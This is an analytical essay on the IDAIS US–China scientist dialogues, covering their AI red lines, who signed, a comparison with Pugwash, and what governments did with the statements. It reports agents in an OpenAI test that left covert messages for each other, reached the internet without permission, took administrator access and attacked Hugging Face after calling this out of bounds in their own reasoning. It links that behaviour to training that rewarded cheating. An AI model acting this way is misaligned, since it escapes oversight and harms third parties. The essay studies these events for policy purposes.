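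Several Beijing signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, responded in the October letter on containment, but its recommendations did not include declaring that a red line had been crossed. This was probably sensible. OpenAI had never signed the Beijing statement, so accusing it of a breach would have started an argument about the wording when the signatories wanted companies to disconnect their models.

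The nearest thing to an enforced red line was a company's own decision. In late September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. This is roughly what the signatories wanted when a system fails a safety test. But OpenAI chose the test, judged the result and decided how to respond, and it could reverse the decision on its own.

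### Fixed lines or graded responses

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about any existential risk from AI. Some security researchers similarly blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's failure to isolate its test environment properly.

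OpenAI's own account contains good evidence for this. An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not grasp what this meant. The company had also left out protections it gives to customers. When it later ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

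But poor isolation explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them continued an attack that they had described in their own reasoning as out of bounds. OpenAI attributed that behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. LeCun's objection also does little to weaken the case for the red lines themselves, because three of them concern what a system is able to do. A model that can break into another company's servers has that ability however well its developer isolates it.

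Another critic, a researcher at CICIR (the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations), accepted the danger but rejected the single line. In September 2026 the researcher proposed grading changes in risk and matching them with levels of response. The London signatories had moved in a similar direction in April with their thresholds of cyber capability.

OpenAI's timeline shows what grading could add. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. A month later, agents gained administrator access to an internal service. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A single line against harmful cyberattacks would have triggered no response until July at the earliest. Graded lines might have required staff to notify the safety team after the message, halt the test after the unauthorised internet access, and halt the whole training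 run after the administrator access. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

A drawback of grading incidents is that every extra level adds another boundary to argue about. A developer under commercial pressure could keep grading its incidents one level too low, and two governments could agree on the facts but disagree about the level. With a prohibition, by contrast, nobody can comply by promising a slightly stronger response next time.

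Defenders of the red lines reply that a line can focus attention without being exact. The history of the replication line gives them some support. Pan and colleagues cited international consensus statements as a reason to study self-replication, and within a year of the Beijing meeting they had published a definition, a procedure and results that others could challenge. The debate that followed was about whether copying files on a prepared machine should count as self-replication, which was far more specific than anything in the Beijing statement. But developers also had their own reasons for testing replication, so the statement only partly explains this work.

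Attention is a modest result for a red line to produce, and it may not last. If researchers announce a crossing and nothing follows, people will take the next announcement less seriously, even if it concerns a system that really can spread and resist removal. Waiting for better proof is not safe either. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities responsibly. The Hugging Face attack supplied realistic evidence only because OpenAI had lost control of its experiment.

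## Participants and procedure compared with the early Pugwash conferences

The lists of names that IDAIS publishes with its statements are the best public record of who takes part in the dialogues. No staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed any of the first four statements.

### Who signed

The table sorts people by where they work, not by nationality. Researchers include staff of state-backed institutes. Officials are people listed with a current or former post in a government, a court or an intergovernmental organisation. They also include Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who is listed without a post. Organisers are staff of SAIF and FAR.AI. The last column covers people from think tanks, charities and a standards body, and three people listed without a post.

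| Meeting | Signatories | At Chinese institutions | Elsewhere | Researchers | Company staff | Officials | Organisers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

People at Chinese institutions made up about a fifth of the signatories in England and a third in Venice, but roughly half in Beijing and Shanghai, partly because local hosts signed there. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI signed in Beijing, and five people from the two host institutes signed in Shanghai.

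Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the four statements, and 30 of them signed only one. Six signed all four: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of SAIF. Ya-Qin Zhang may be a seventh. His name is missing from the Venice list, although IDAIS's account of that meeting says he took part. The text of Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four conveners among the London signatories. They include Bengio, Yao and Russell, who have therefore signed all five statements.

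The core of six consists mostly of people who convene or run the meetings, and only Yao works in China. Other participants from China have also returned repeatedly. Five of the eight people who signed three of the first four statements work there, including Fu Ying and Xue Lan. The group has also become more settled. In Beijing 11 of the 24 signatories had signed before, and in Shanghai 21 of the 32 had, though some increase was inevitable as the number of past signatories grew. Guest and colleagues had told organisers to weigh the stronger relationships that come from repeated meetings against the greater number that come from inviting new people, and IDAIS seems to have moved towards inviting the same people back.

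Many of the same people also appear in other international documents on AI safety. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also lists Russell, Yao and Zhang. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists three IDAIS signatories among its contributors: Saad Siddiqui of SAIF, Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and Hu Naying of a Chinese state research academy. Because of this overlap, a government should not treat agreement between these documents and the IDAIS statements as agreement between independent groups of experts.

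### Who is missing

Seven people from companies signed at least one of the four statements, and six of them worked for Chinese firms. These six were Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance, Zhu Yibo, who co-founded the model developer StepFun, Tian Tian of the AI firm RealAI, and the investor Tian Suning. The seventh was Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic and professor at New York University. He signed in Venice and again in Shanghai, so an employee of a leading American developer can evidently sign such a statement, even in China. The count excludes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and signed in Shanghai, because he is listed as an adviser to xAI rather than an employee.

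The Chinese side also has gaps, as nobody listed an affiliation with DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent. IDAIS does not publish its invitations, so outsiders cannot tell which companies declined and which it never invited.

No serving American official signed. Track II dialogues exclude people who speak for their governments, but officials can attend in a personal capacity. Ong Chen Hui signed in Venice while working for a Singapore government agency. The only American whose entry mentions public office is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court.

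The lists also include nobody well known for doubting that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun is the most obvious absence, since he shared a Turing Award with two of the regular signatories. The Beijing list came closest to a range of views on this question, because Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed it without having previously shown much concern about frontier AI.

A list of signatories leaves out anyone who rejected the text. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people at the Shanghai meeting, but he is not on the list. Disagreement is an unlikely reason, since his laboratory co-hosted the meeting and two of its researchers signed. Leo Szilard also attended the 1957 meeting, but his name is not on its statement. The number of signatories is therefore only a minimum for the number of participants, and the signatories probably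 agreed with one another more than the participants as a whole did.

### Closeness to the technology

Some of the scientists who met in 1957, including Szilard and Joseph Rotblat, had worked on the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. Neither was designing weapons by then, but both understood how a bomb worked, and the basic physics had not changed.

Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are in a similar position, because their research made today's AI systems possible but they do not run the laboratories that train the largest ones. Their distance matters more than Szilard's did, because a frontier model can be obsolete within a year and many of the facts that bear on its safety are held inside the company, such as what its monitors recorded and which protections the engineers switched off for a test. Even a distinguished academic outside the company could not have known that OpenAI's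 agents had been leaving each other messages for two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

The Chinese participants had closer ties to the developers of the systems under discussion than the Americans did. The signatories included heads or senior scientists of Zhipu, StepFun and the Beijing Academy of AI, and research staff of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Bowman was the only American participant employed by a leading developer. Several Chinese participants could therefore have explained how much of a burden it would be for their own organisations to open their records to inspectors, but hardly anyone could have done so for the largest American companies.

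### Closeness to government

Guest and colleagues predicted that Chinese participants in AI dialogues would be closer to their government than Western participants, a milder form of the Soviet imbalance in Pugwash. The participant lists support this. Fu Ying spent her career in diplomacy, and several other Chinese signatories hold posts in state bodies. The Carnegie Endowment attributes China's AI safety association to "policy entrepreneurs" within the country's system of AI governance, a description that would fit Xue Lan.

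The Western side of Pugwash reduced the imbalance in about three years, as people close to policy, such as Jerome Wiesner, began to attend. IDAIS had been running for almost two years by the Shanghai meeting and had no equivalent of Wiesner on its lists. Its lists did include a former Irish president, a former head of the British government's AI office and an OECD official. They gave it some access to European governments, but most frontier AI companies are American.

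The proposal for sealed seismic stations moved quickly in 1962 because scientists on both sides could take it to negotiators. Ideas from IDAIS can reach officials in Beijing fairly directly, but their route to Washington is longer and less certain. However, officials may have attended without signing, and some participants may advise Washington privately.

### Range of opinion

Pugwash brought together communists and anti-communists, and by the early 1960s it also included people whose work was to plan for nuclear war, such as Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, the Soviet general Nikolai Talensky and Henry Kissinger. Participants disagreed about deterrence, inspections and disarmament, but they agreed that hydrogen bombs could destroy a city, because the American and Soviet governments had both tested them.

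IDAIS participants come from rival countries and from universities, companies and charities, but they broadly agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Leading computer scientists still disagree about this, whereas the Pugwash organisers could not have found a serious physicist who doubted the power of the hydrogen bomb. A group that leaves out those who reject the risk therefore leaves out one side of the main scientific argument about AI.

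Guest and colleagues wanted participants with a mixture of opinions about the rival countries, but they recommended people who see the problem under discussion realistically, want to solve it and will look beyond official positions. Organisers who already consider AI extremely dangerous can easily read "realistically" as agreement with them.

The early Pugwash meetings also had a wider geographic range. The signatories of 1957 came from ten countries, including Japan, and the third conference drew people from twenty. Apart from the OECD, the institutions on the four IDAIS lists are in eight countries, and none is in Japan, India, Russia, Africa or Latin America. The narrower range saves time in a discussion between Americans and Chinese, but it also makes it easier for other governments to dismiss a statement as the opinion of the countries that build the technology.

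### How the meetings run

IDAIS meetings are shorter than most of the early Pugwash conferences. The Beijing meeting lasted two days, the Venice and London meetings lasted three, and the Shanghai dates cover four. The first Pugwash meeting also lasted four days, but the second, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, lasted almost two weeks, and the Moscow conference of 1960 lasted nine days. IDAIS held three meetings in its first eleven months and then one every nine or ten months. Pugwash held its third conference in the year after its first, and in 1962 it held two within weeks of each other.

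Both series keep the discussion private. IDAIS publishes the final text, the signatories' names and a short account of each meeting, but not drafts or records of who argued for what. It discloses more about its audience than most private dialogues do. For example, it reported that the officials who heard the Beijing proposal "expressed enthusiasm", though it didn't name them.

IDAIS is most unusual in how quickly it produces its statements. According to IDAIS, participants in Beijing and Venice produced the text in one day of discussions and presented it to officials or policymakers the next day. Tsinghua AIR reports that participants in London spent three days drafting and signing a text of well over a thousand words, on subjects ranging from old hospital software to models trained on genomes.

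The London text has twelve priorities. If thirty people spent an eight-hour day on them, each priority would get forty minutes, or eighty seconds per person. Either most participants said little about most of the text, or somebody had prepared much of it in advance. Preparing a text is sensible, but it gives whoever drafts it a great deal of influence, because people with little time tend to correct sentences rather than ask whether a whole section should be there.

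The 1957 participants worked at a similar pace and published a statement at the end of their meeting. As Pugwash grew, its leaders relied more on working groups, private papers and short press notices. IDAIS has followed the early practice by publishing a signed statement after every meeting.

Between conferences, the Continuing Committee and the national groups continued Pugwash's work. IDAIS depends on SAIF, whose staff include policy researchers who also sign the statements. IDAIS's public accounts mention no national groups or standing working groups. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for discussions with Yao and other experts, according to Tsinghua University. Visits like this maintain relationships between meetings, but they depend on the organisers. A Chinese national group with its own secretary could raise a subject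 that SAIF had not thought of, or continue if SAIF lost its funding.

Working groups would help most with the unfinished red lines. Guest and colleagues cite Jones, who wrote a handbook on Track II dialogue and suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might agree where a larger delegation had reached deadlock, because they know the same job. The AI equivalent might be six engineers who test models for self-replication. They could spend several months deciding how much human help a system may have before its success no longer counts as self-replication, and bring a definition to the next meeting.

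### Publicity, candour and sceptics

Unlike private talks, a signed statement gives journalists and officials something to quote and shows each government that the other country's experts are worried too. Famous signatories strengthen the effect, and participants who have signed publicly may find it harder to take the opposite position at home.

The need for a statement affects who is invited. Organisers who want a text by the third day have a strong reason to avoid anyone likely to refuse to sign. A well-known scientist who attended and did not sign could become the main news story, and one who demanded changes could use up the available time. So the organisers invite people who probably agree, the participants leave whatever still divides them out of the text, and the statement then looks like strong evidence of agreement.

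The unanimous support for the Beijing red lines is weak evidence of how widely senior AI researchers accept them. If 90 per cent of those researchers accepted the lines, the chance that 24 picked at random would all do so would be only about 8 per cent. If 60 per cent accepted them, the chance would be around one in 200,000. Discussion may have changed some minds, and vague wording makes any text easier to sign, but the organisers' careful selection of participants is the simplest explanation for the unanimity. The list of signatories does show that concerned scientists in China and the West could agree with each other, which was less obvious beforehand and politically more useful.

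Supporters tend to judge the meetings by their texts. Gardels praised Venice for reaching "the most substantive consensus so far". It can also be valuable for participants to discover exactly why they disagree, but a meeting that achieved this would be a failure by that standard. In another of Jones's examples, two groups each thought their own side's politics were complicated and the other side's were orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. Pointing this out broke the deadlock.

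The organisers have reasonable arguments for a small group that shares a starting point. Guest and colleagues note that if every possible harm from AI is on the agenda, participants can discuss each one only superficially. Spending a three-day meeting on whether the danger exists would also leave no time for progress on verification, and scientists already debate that question in public. Siddiqui, speaking for himself to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, thinks the harder geopolitical questions need small, narrowly focused talks between two or a few countries.

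His argument is a good reason to keep the meeting small but a weaker reason to exclude sceptics, since a group of thirty could include three of them without growing. Sceptics would also help to find flaws. In 1962 the physicist Lev Artsimovitch took less than a minute to see that Brennan's remote lock would make its headquarters a target. A critic in Beijing might have asked just as quickly how anyone would decide that a system had gained power "unduly", and the signatories would have had to answer before they published.

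Including sceptics would also prepare the participants for the arguments they will meet in government, especially in Washington. A sceptic's support for a measure would count for more than another signature from the core group. LeCun believes the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, which is a good reason to isolate test models properly. But he did not sign the October letter that asked for this, so sceptics may not sign even when they agree with a measure.

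Organisers can avoid some of this difficulty by not asking participants to sign a joint statement. In December 2024 Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought more than 20 specialists from at least six countries to a closed workshop on safety testing. They published a summary of common views, attributed nothing to individuals and stated that the participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. Sceptics could attend without risking their reputations, and the organisers could report disagreement as easily as agreement.

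About 200 people attended the 1962 Pugwash conference in London, but only six signed the proposal for sealed seismic stations. The others did not have to accept it, and critics could improve it without signing. If IDAIS worked this way, some participants could publish a precise test for one red line while others still doubted that the line was necessary. The text would have fewer famous signatories and would probably attract less attention than the Beijing statement did, but specialists could use it.

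## What governments have done with the statements

IDAIS participants address nearly all their demands to governments. By late 2026, after three years of these demands, governments had begun to act on some of the dangers they had raised. China had updated its national framework for AI safety, and the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI. It is much harder to establish whether the scientists influenced these steps.

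Evidence of influence comes in four grades. The first and weakest is contact, where an official heard a proposal. The second is citation, where an official text or speech names the meeting or its statement. The third is borrowed wording, where an official uses a phrase so unusual that it probably came from the meeting. The fourth and strongest is a changed decision, which historians can prove only if they know what the government would have done had the scientists not met. The record may understate influence, since an official who takes an idea from a private meeting may have good reasons not to say so. Even the clearest case from Pugwash, the sealed seismic stations of 1962, securely reaches only the third grade.

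### Access to officials in China

The best evidence that governments have paid attention to IDAIS is that Chinese officials heard the scientists' proposals at the Beijing meeting in 2024 and after the Shanghai meeting in 2025. Both accounts come from the organisers. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, their account of the Beijing meeting, names Kai-Fu Lee, head of the AI developer 01.ai, but no official or ministry. The organisers report that the officials were enthusiastic, but enthusiasm is easy to express in front of famous visitors. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in the audience made AI policy or acted on the proposals afterwards.

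Some Chinese signatories hold positions that give them more lasting access to officials. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng are among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI, an American advocacy group, describes as China's own AI safety institute. They can presumably bring officials an idea from an IDAIS meeting whenever it becomes relevant, without waiting for a formal presentation.

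The three scientists did not get this standing from IDAIS. Zeng briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI in July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, and Yao was already one of China's most celebrated computer scientists. But all three had signed the Beijing red lines before taking up these roles, so publicly warning of an AI catastrophe evidently did not disqualify them. The roles still count only as contact, though of an unusually good kind. They would merit a higher grade if someone identified advice that one of the three brought from an IDAIS meeting and that the government then used.

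### Two Chinese frameworks

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a risk framework in which five of the seven areas match dangers in the Beijing statement. The overlap suggests borrowed wording, but the framework has no separate area for power seeking.

The timing also allows for some influence, since the laboratory's director proposed red lines in July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting. However, AI companies in the West were already testing for several of these dangers, and Chinese officials have long used "red line" in other fields, for example for the minimum area of farmland the country must keep. Neither the list nor the phrase is distinctive enough to prove that it came from IDAIS.

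The framework is also weak evidence about the government, because a laboratory and a non-profit wrote it, and both are closely involved in IDAIS. Even an explicit reference to IDAIS in it would come from participants citing their own work, not from officials.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities released on 14 September 2026, is better evidence of official thinking. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), the framework updates the government's classification of AI risks and recommends technical safeguards and governance measures. The next day, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control".

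ETV Bharat's story mentions neither IDAIS nor red lines, although a short news story probably wouldn't list a framework's sources. General language about control is not enough to show that the framework drew on IDAIS, since China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had already told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. Better evidence would be a rule that requires human approval and assistance for replication, or one that forbids AI to mislead its designers about the other red lines. Nobody has publicly shown that the framework contains either rule, so a link to IDAIS has not been established.

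The nearest case of citation involves a different document, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. In May 2026 CICIR, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on relations with the United States that cited the report as evidence that AI was advancing fast and that managing its risks had become a global issue. The IDAIS scientists' other work is cited more widely than their signed statements, perhaps because an analyst can support a factual claim more easily with a survey of the evidence than with a list of demands.

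### The United States and Europe

No American or European official is known to have cited an IDAIS statement, although a reference in a speech or committee paper could easily go unnoticed. The documented contacts are also weaker than in China. Mary Robinson, who heard the Venice proposals, had long since left office. In April 2026, ten days after the London meeting, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng took part in a public discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders, but it happened outside IDAIS and Sanders holds no executive office.

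The London signatories asked for tests before deployment and early access for defenders. Six weeks later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order with similar measures. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, and directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to help companies find and repair flaws in their software.

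The differences are at least as important. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order is voluntary, expressly rules out compulsory licensing and does not directly mention testing. The London signatories wanted legally binding thresholds, with delays that depended on the results. A flaw that takes 60 days to repair would still be unrepaired at the end of a 30-day window.

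The order resembles the London statement but does not cite it or borrow its wording, and the similarity probably has a common cause. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much greater hacking ability than its predecessors, and both the scientists and the White House had to consider what to do about such models. Federal testers also already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, dating from 2024.

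The clearest recent change in Europe was in the opposite direction, as the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. This is weak evidence about IDAIS's influence, because its participants were mostly concerned with frontier models. Bengio has had more success as an individual. Besides leading the international report, he now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa. The co-chairs deliberately make no policy recommendations because they think that would politicise the evidence. Bengio can therefore reach all 193 UN members through the panel, but cannot use it to promote the IDAIS demands.

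### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former American official who directs the Brookings Institution's China centre, calls the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast with his colleague David Edelman. He says the diplomats had not prepared, so the two sides arrived expecting different agendas and results.

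In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the Geneva talks with producing this understanding. Hass's criticism makes that claim less certain. There is even less reason to credit IDAIS, because its participants had written about AI that helps people build weapons or escapes control, not about AI that advises a nuclear commander.

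The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue during Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected it to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, as Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports. China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably because it was the first under the trade arrangement.

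Gottstein and Matz observed that sound advice often fails because it goes to the wrong office. Now that AI is part of the trade talks, a scientist with a good proposal for testing frontier models would have to interest the US Treasury.

Later in September the presidents met in Washington and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and on further talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the deal, which differ slightly. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese text used "AI" and "in November 2026".

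The incident channel could be useful after a case like the attack on Hugging Face. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could say at once that it had not ordered the attack. But the governments have to decide what they must report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The Beijing red lines have the same weakness.

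On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official talks have come to the IDAIS programme. However, the Venice signatories wanted developers to prove to an authority that their systems were safe, while the exchange of methods Bessent described would not oblige companies to do anything.

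Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. Bessent later said on television that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. This would go much further than the understanding on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

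No known report confirms that the planned November exchange took place or describes what officials discussed. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as the 27th and says that the two sides had recently confirmed it. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month, which suggests that the presidents' meeting did not count as the session.

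None of these accounts credits the IDAIS scientists with the official talks. The closest thing to a link is a preview of the November agenda by the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Its writer spoke to leading participants in US–China Track II dialogues, a former OpenAI engineer, a Californian state senator and people connected with the Chinese negotiators.

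The writer expected officials to work on a shared grading of AI risks, including a definition of severe loss of control, and to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if a side fails to report. The Venice signatories had asked for similar incident reporting, and a CICIR researcher had proposed graded risks. But the preview does not name the Track II dialogues or say who suggested each item. It is good evidence that people close to the subject were talking to both unofficial participants and negotiators, which puts the unnamed dialogues in the "contact" grade.

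### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy have run a better-connected unofficial dialogue, on AI and national security, since 2019. It is bilateral and brings together security specialists, including former officials, whereas IDAIS relies mainly on computer scientists from several countries. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says the dialogue's work "helps inform official discussions" but gives no example.

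In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, two participants published proposals under their own names. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted red lines that would stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

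Jiang's most useful proposal may be a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the American and Chinese governments could both claim to be keeping the same promise even if one required an officer to approve each target and the other let an officer approve a whole operation in advance. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, lacks such a definition.

He explained the hotline with the example of a defensive AI system that responds automatically to suspicious activity. The other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A call could prevent this, but only if someone answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have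 decided what to say. That could take days, while AI systems would act within minutes.

The presidents agreed on an incident channel within weeks of Jiang's article. The timing does not prove influence, because officials were already preparing the summit and countries have used hotlines since the Cold War. In May, on the eve of the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director and a participant in the dialogue, had publicly proposed ways to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had done the same two days later. The dialogue's participants therefore promoted the idea early enough to have influenced the agreement, but so did others. Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals, and the evidence again shows only contact and resemblance.

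Edelman, who has also worked in government, gives a reason why it may never go further. He says Track II dialogues are valuable partly because participants can explore possible policies while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every question, so they can use outsiders' work or ignore it. If they use it quietly, the dialogue succeeds without leaving a trace. Edelman and Hass have an interest in saying this about a dialogue they belong to, but the point is sound, so the absence of citations is only weak evidence against influence.

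IDAIS gives up some of that deniability by publishing signed demands. An official who adopts one may appear to be giving in to a campaign, and a rival's negotiators can look up where it came from. Writers from Brookings and Tsinghua also publish, but as individuals, so a government can accept part of an article without rejecting a consensus of famous scientists. The subjects also matter, because both governments already have departments responsible for nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, but neither government has comparable experience with systems that deceive their developers.

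### What worries Chinese leaders

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued before the Washington summit that American AI safety experts too often assume China shares their fears. He said Chinese leaders and company founders worry less that AI threatens human existence. American companies are trying to build AI that improves itself and think a sudden acceleration may be near. Chinese companies are working on this too, but they have less computing power and expect the acceleration to be a long way off. They would have little reason to accept a slowdown while trying to catch up.

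Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are more worried about politics and social order. They do not want AI to produce fake videos of leaders or forbidden remarks about Taiwan, make people emotionally dependent on chatbots, or help start a mass movement against the Communist Party. Most new public models in China must be registered and pass tests before release. This sounds like the system the Ditchley signatories wanted, but the tests are generally aimed at these political and social dangers.

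If Chan is right, IDAIS may give its Western participants a misleading picture of China. Pugwash had to deal with Soviet scientists who arrived with their government's instructions. The danger in IDAIS is that Chinese scientists sincerely share the Western scientists' fears but do not represent their government's priorities. Agreement between the two groups would then be weak evidence that their governments could agree.

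Considerable evidence contradicts the strong version of Chan's argument, and Chan provides some of it himself. The head of China's main security agency warned that AI could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration spoke of "extreme loss of control" after the American break-ins. State media covered the Hugging Face attack widely. On 17 July 2026, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems to prevent loss of control. OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face four days later, so that admission cannot have prompted his speech.

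MIRI has collected many similar statements, going back to Zhang Jun's in 2023. They show that Chinese officials, as well as scientists, have discussed loss of control. They do not show that it has become Beijing's main concern, because MIRI selected them to show that China is willing to cooperate, and a speech commits a government to less than a regulation does. Chan's narrower claim, that Chinese leaders give loss of control lower priority than American AI safety experts do, still fits the regulations well.

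### Prepared ideas or national interest

One explanation of the record is that the dialogues prepared ideas that governments took up once events forced them to act. IDAIS participants discussed red lines, early warning and verification before governments were under much pressure to address them. Then Mythos and the break-ins of 2026 made the dangers concrete, and officials needed proposals quickly. By then, several Chinese signatories held posts that allowed them to provide such proposals. The IDAIS statements covered incident reporting, testing models before release and keeping AI under human control before official talks did. If this explanation is right, there was no reason to expect governments to act in 2024, because they would draw on the dialogues' work only in a crisis.

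The other explanation is that governments acted for their own reasons and would have done much the same without the dialogues. Neither the US nor China wants terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks, or wants to mistake an accident for an act of war. China's government published its own proposal for international AI governance on 20 October 2023, before the Ditchley signatories released theirs. The presidents also had wider motives for announcing cooperation, since they were trying to preserve a trade truce while the US tightened its controls on advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* presents the warmth of the Shenzhen summit largely as a Chinese attempt to limit those controls.

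National interest explains the timing better. The talks resumed when the presidents met, stalled when their staff were not ready, and followed the trade negotiation schedule. Trump had little sympathy with the scientists' case. A week and a half before he agreed to the incident channel, he compared warnings about AI to a "global warming scam". It is hard to believe that appeals from researchers changed his mind in the meantime, and he could want the channel without sharing their fears.

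The content of the agreements also supports this explanation, because governments have adopted only the least distinctive IDAIS ideas. Many people with no connection to the series have proposed hotlines, incident reports and human control. The more unusual IDAIS demands include spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, making market access depend on an international audit, and requiring a quantitative safety case before a powerful model can proceed. None of these appears in the published outcomes of the US–China talks. In his Caixin article of 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still proposing that the two governments next discuss developers' duties before release.

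However, national interest does not explain everything. A government can decide for its own reasons to hold talks and still depend on outsiders to tell it what a severe loss of control would look like. Hass thinks the Biden-era talks failed partly for lack of preparation, and experts can help governments prepare through joint technical work. The dialogues may therefore have affected what Chinese officials understood more than what either president decided. This is plausible, particularly given the roles of Yao, Xue and Zeng, but no official has publicly confirmed it.

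A better test will be possible if the two governments publish their definitions of a reportable incident or a severe loss of control. Negotiators would have to agree on precise wording, which historians could compare with what the scientists wrote first.
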